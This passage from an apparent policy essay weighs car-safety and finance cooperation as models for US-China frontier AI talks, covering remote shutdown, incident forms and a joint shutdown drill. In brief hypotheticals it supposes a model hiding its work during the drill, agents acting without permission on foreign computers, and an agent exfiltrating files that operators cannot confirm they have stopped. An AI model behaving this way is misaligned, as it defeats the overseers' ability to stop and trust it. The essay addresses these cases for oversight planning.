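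The vehicle experts have also started work on shutdown. For the October meeting, the UK listed types of remote support that need a clear definition, including "remote termination", which disables a car's automated driving until somebody lifts the order. Whoever defines it has to decide who may give the order, how the car comes to a safe stop and what happens if the connection fails. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous AI agent on thousands of computers would face the same three questions.

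Members of the drafting group also know whom to contact, because the group held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in two years. In finance, the link to the frontier talks is more direct, since Bessent's Treasury and the NFRA both belong to the FSB. MIIT handles the car rules and also oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which studies how to test AI for safety, so an official who has worked on either subject could plausibly be asked about the other.

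### The case against

Common car rules may be a poor guide to cooperation on frontier AI, because both carmakers and governments gain from them. A company that can reuse its tests in ten countries saves money, and no country becomes weaker because another's cars brake in time. But governments see frontier models partly as a source of military and economic power, so each has a reason to hide what its best models can do.

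Rivalry over cars is sharper than this suggests. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned automated-driving software with links to China or Russia from cars sold in America, starting with 2027 models. Eighteen months later the United States voted with both countries for the global safety rules. It is encouraging that technical cooperation survived a serious security dispute, but years of shared work on safety did not persuade Washington to trust Chinese software.

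Test methods for frontier models are also harder to share than those for cars. Publishing how a track test with a dummy works doesn't help anyone cause harm. But a test of whether a model can attack a power grid may contain a working attack, and a rival would learn from the result how useful the model is as a weapon. Regulators can also buy a foreign car and crash it, but they can't buy a model that a company only uses internally.

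Supply-chain policy makes this worse. Bessent kept chip controls out of the September proposal, probably because including them would have made it fail. Chips are among the few things about frontier AI that an outsider can count. If the two countries agreed to limit the size of the models they train, they would have to verify compliance, and it is hard to see how they could do so without discussing chips. China's wish to make its own chips would then conflict with any system that let foreigners inspect them.

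Sharing data will be a problem even for cars. In September China issued two mandatory standards, effective October 2027, on the security of location data that connected cars collect. Foreign regulators will probably get summaries of crashes rather than the recordings.

The two sides can also agree on a term but mean different things by it. If a Chinese official reported a case of *shikong*, "loss of control", an American might picture an agent copying itself across the internet when the official meant only a system that performs badly. Such a false alarm could do real harm during a military crisis.

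The main weakness of the sector route is that it is slow. According to Sidley, the car rules took about ten years, and the next amendments aren't due until 2028 and 2029. AI developers release stronger models every few months, so a treaty process that began with the models of December 2026 would be out of date long before the vote.

There is also little sign that sector cooperation has led to cooperation on frontier AI. Presidents and a treasury secretary set up the US-China dialogue, and nothing public suggests that the car talks played a part. Sector cooperation therefore looks more useful as a source of tested methods than as a way to reach frontier agreements on its own. Those methods are valuable mainly if political leaders have already decided to talk, as they now have.

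### Steps that each view supports

| Step | Supporters of the sector route | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bilingual incident form based on facts | Yes | Yes |
| Regular test calls on the US-China channel | Yes | Yes |
| A shared outline for AI agents' safety cases, without company secrets | Yes | Doubtful, but little risk |
| The same shutdown drill on a model that both sides can download | Yes | Probably, since it reveals no secrets |
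| Exchange of tests for dangerous abilities | Later, if trust grows | No |
| Separate frontier talks that eventually include chips | Useful | Essential |
| Limits at home that don't depend on the other country | Yes | Yes, and first |

The shutdown drill, which banks could also run on their own agents, is probably the best of these ideas for researchers. Chinese and American companies both publish the weights of capable models, so laboratories in Shanghai and California could run the drill on the same model. If one laboratory found that the model hid its work in 30 of 1,000 runs and the other found no such cases, they would have to compare their instructions and their definitions of "hid". They would learn more about each other's terms from that comparison than from a joint statement.

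The two governments should first decide which incidents belong in the incident channel. Reports of a faulty nodule detector can go through medical device regulators, and reports of a braking fault through vehicle regulators. The governments could keep the channel for cases where an AI system acts without permission on computers in another country, or where its operators can't confirm that they have stopped it.

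The form should avoid terms such as "loss of control". It could include questions about what the system did, where it is running, and whether staff have tried to stop it and succeeded. Officials could test the form with an invented case, such as a Chinese claims agent that has started sending files to a server in Ohio. They would need to add a question if the American on duty couldn't tell within an hour whether the agent was still running.
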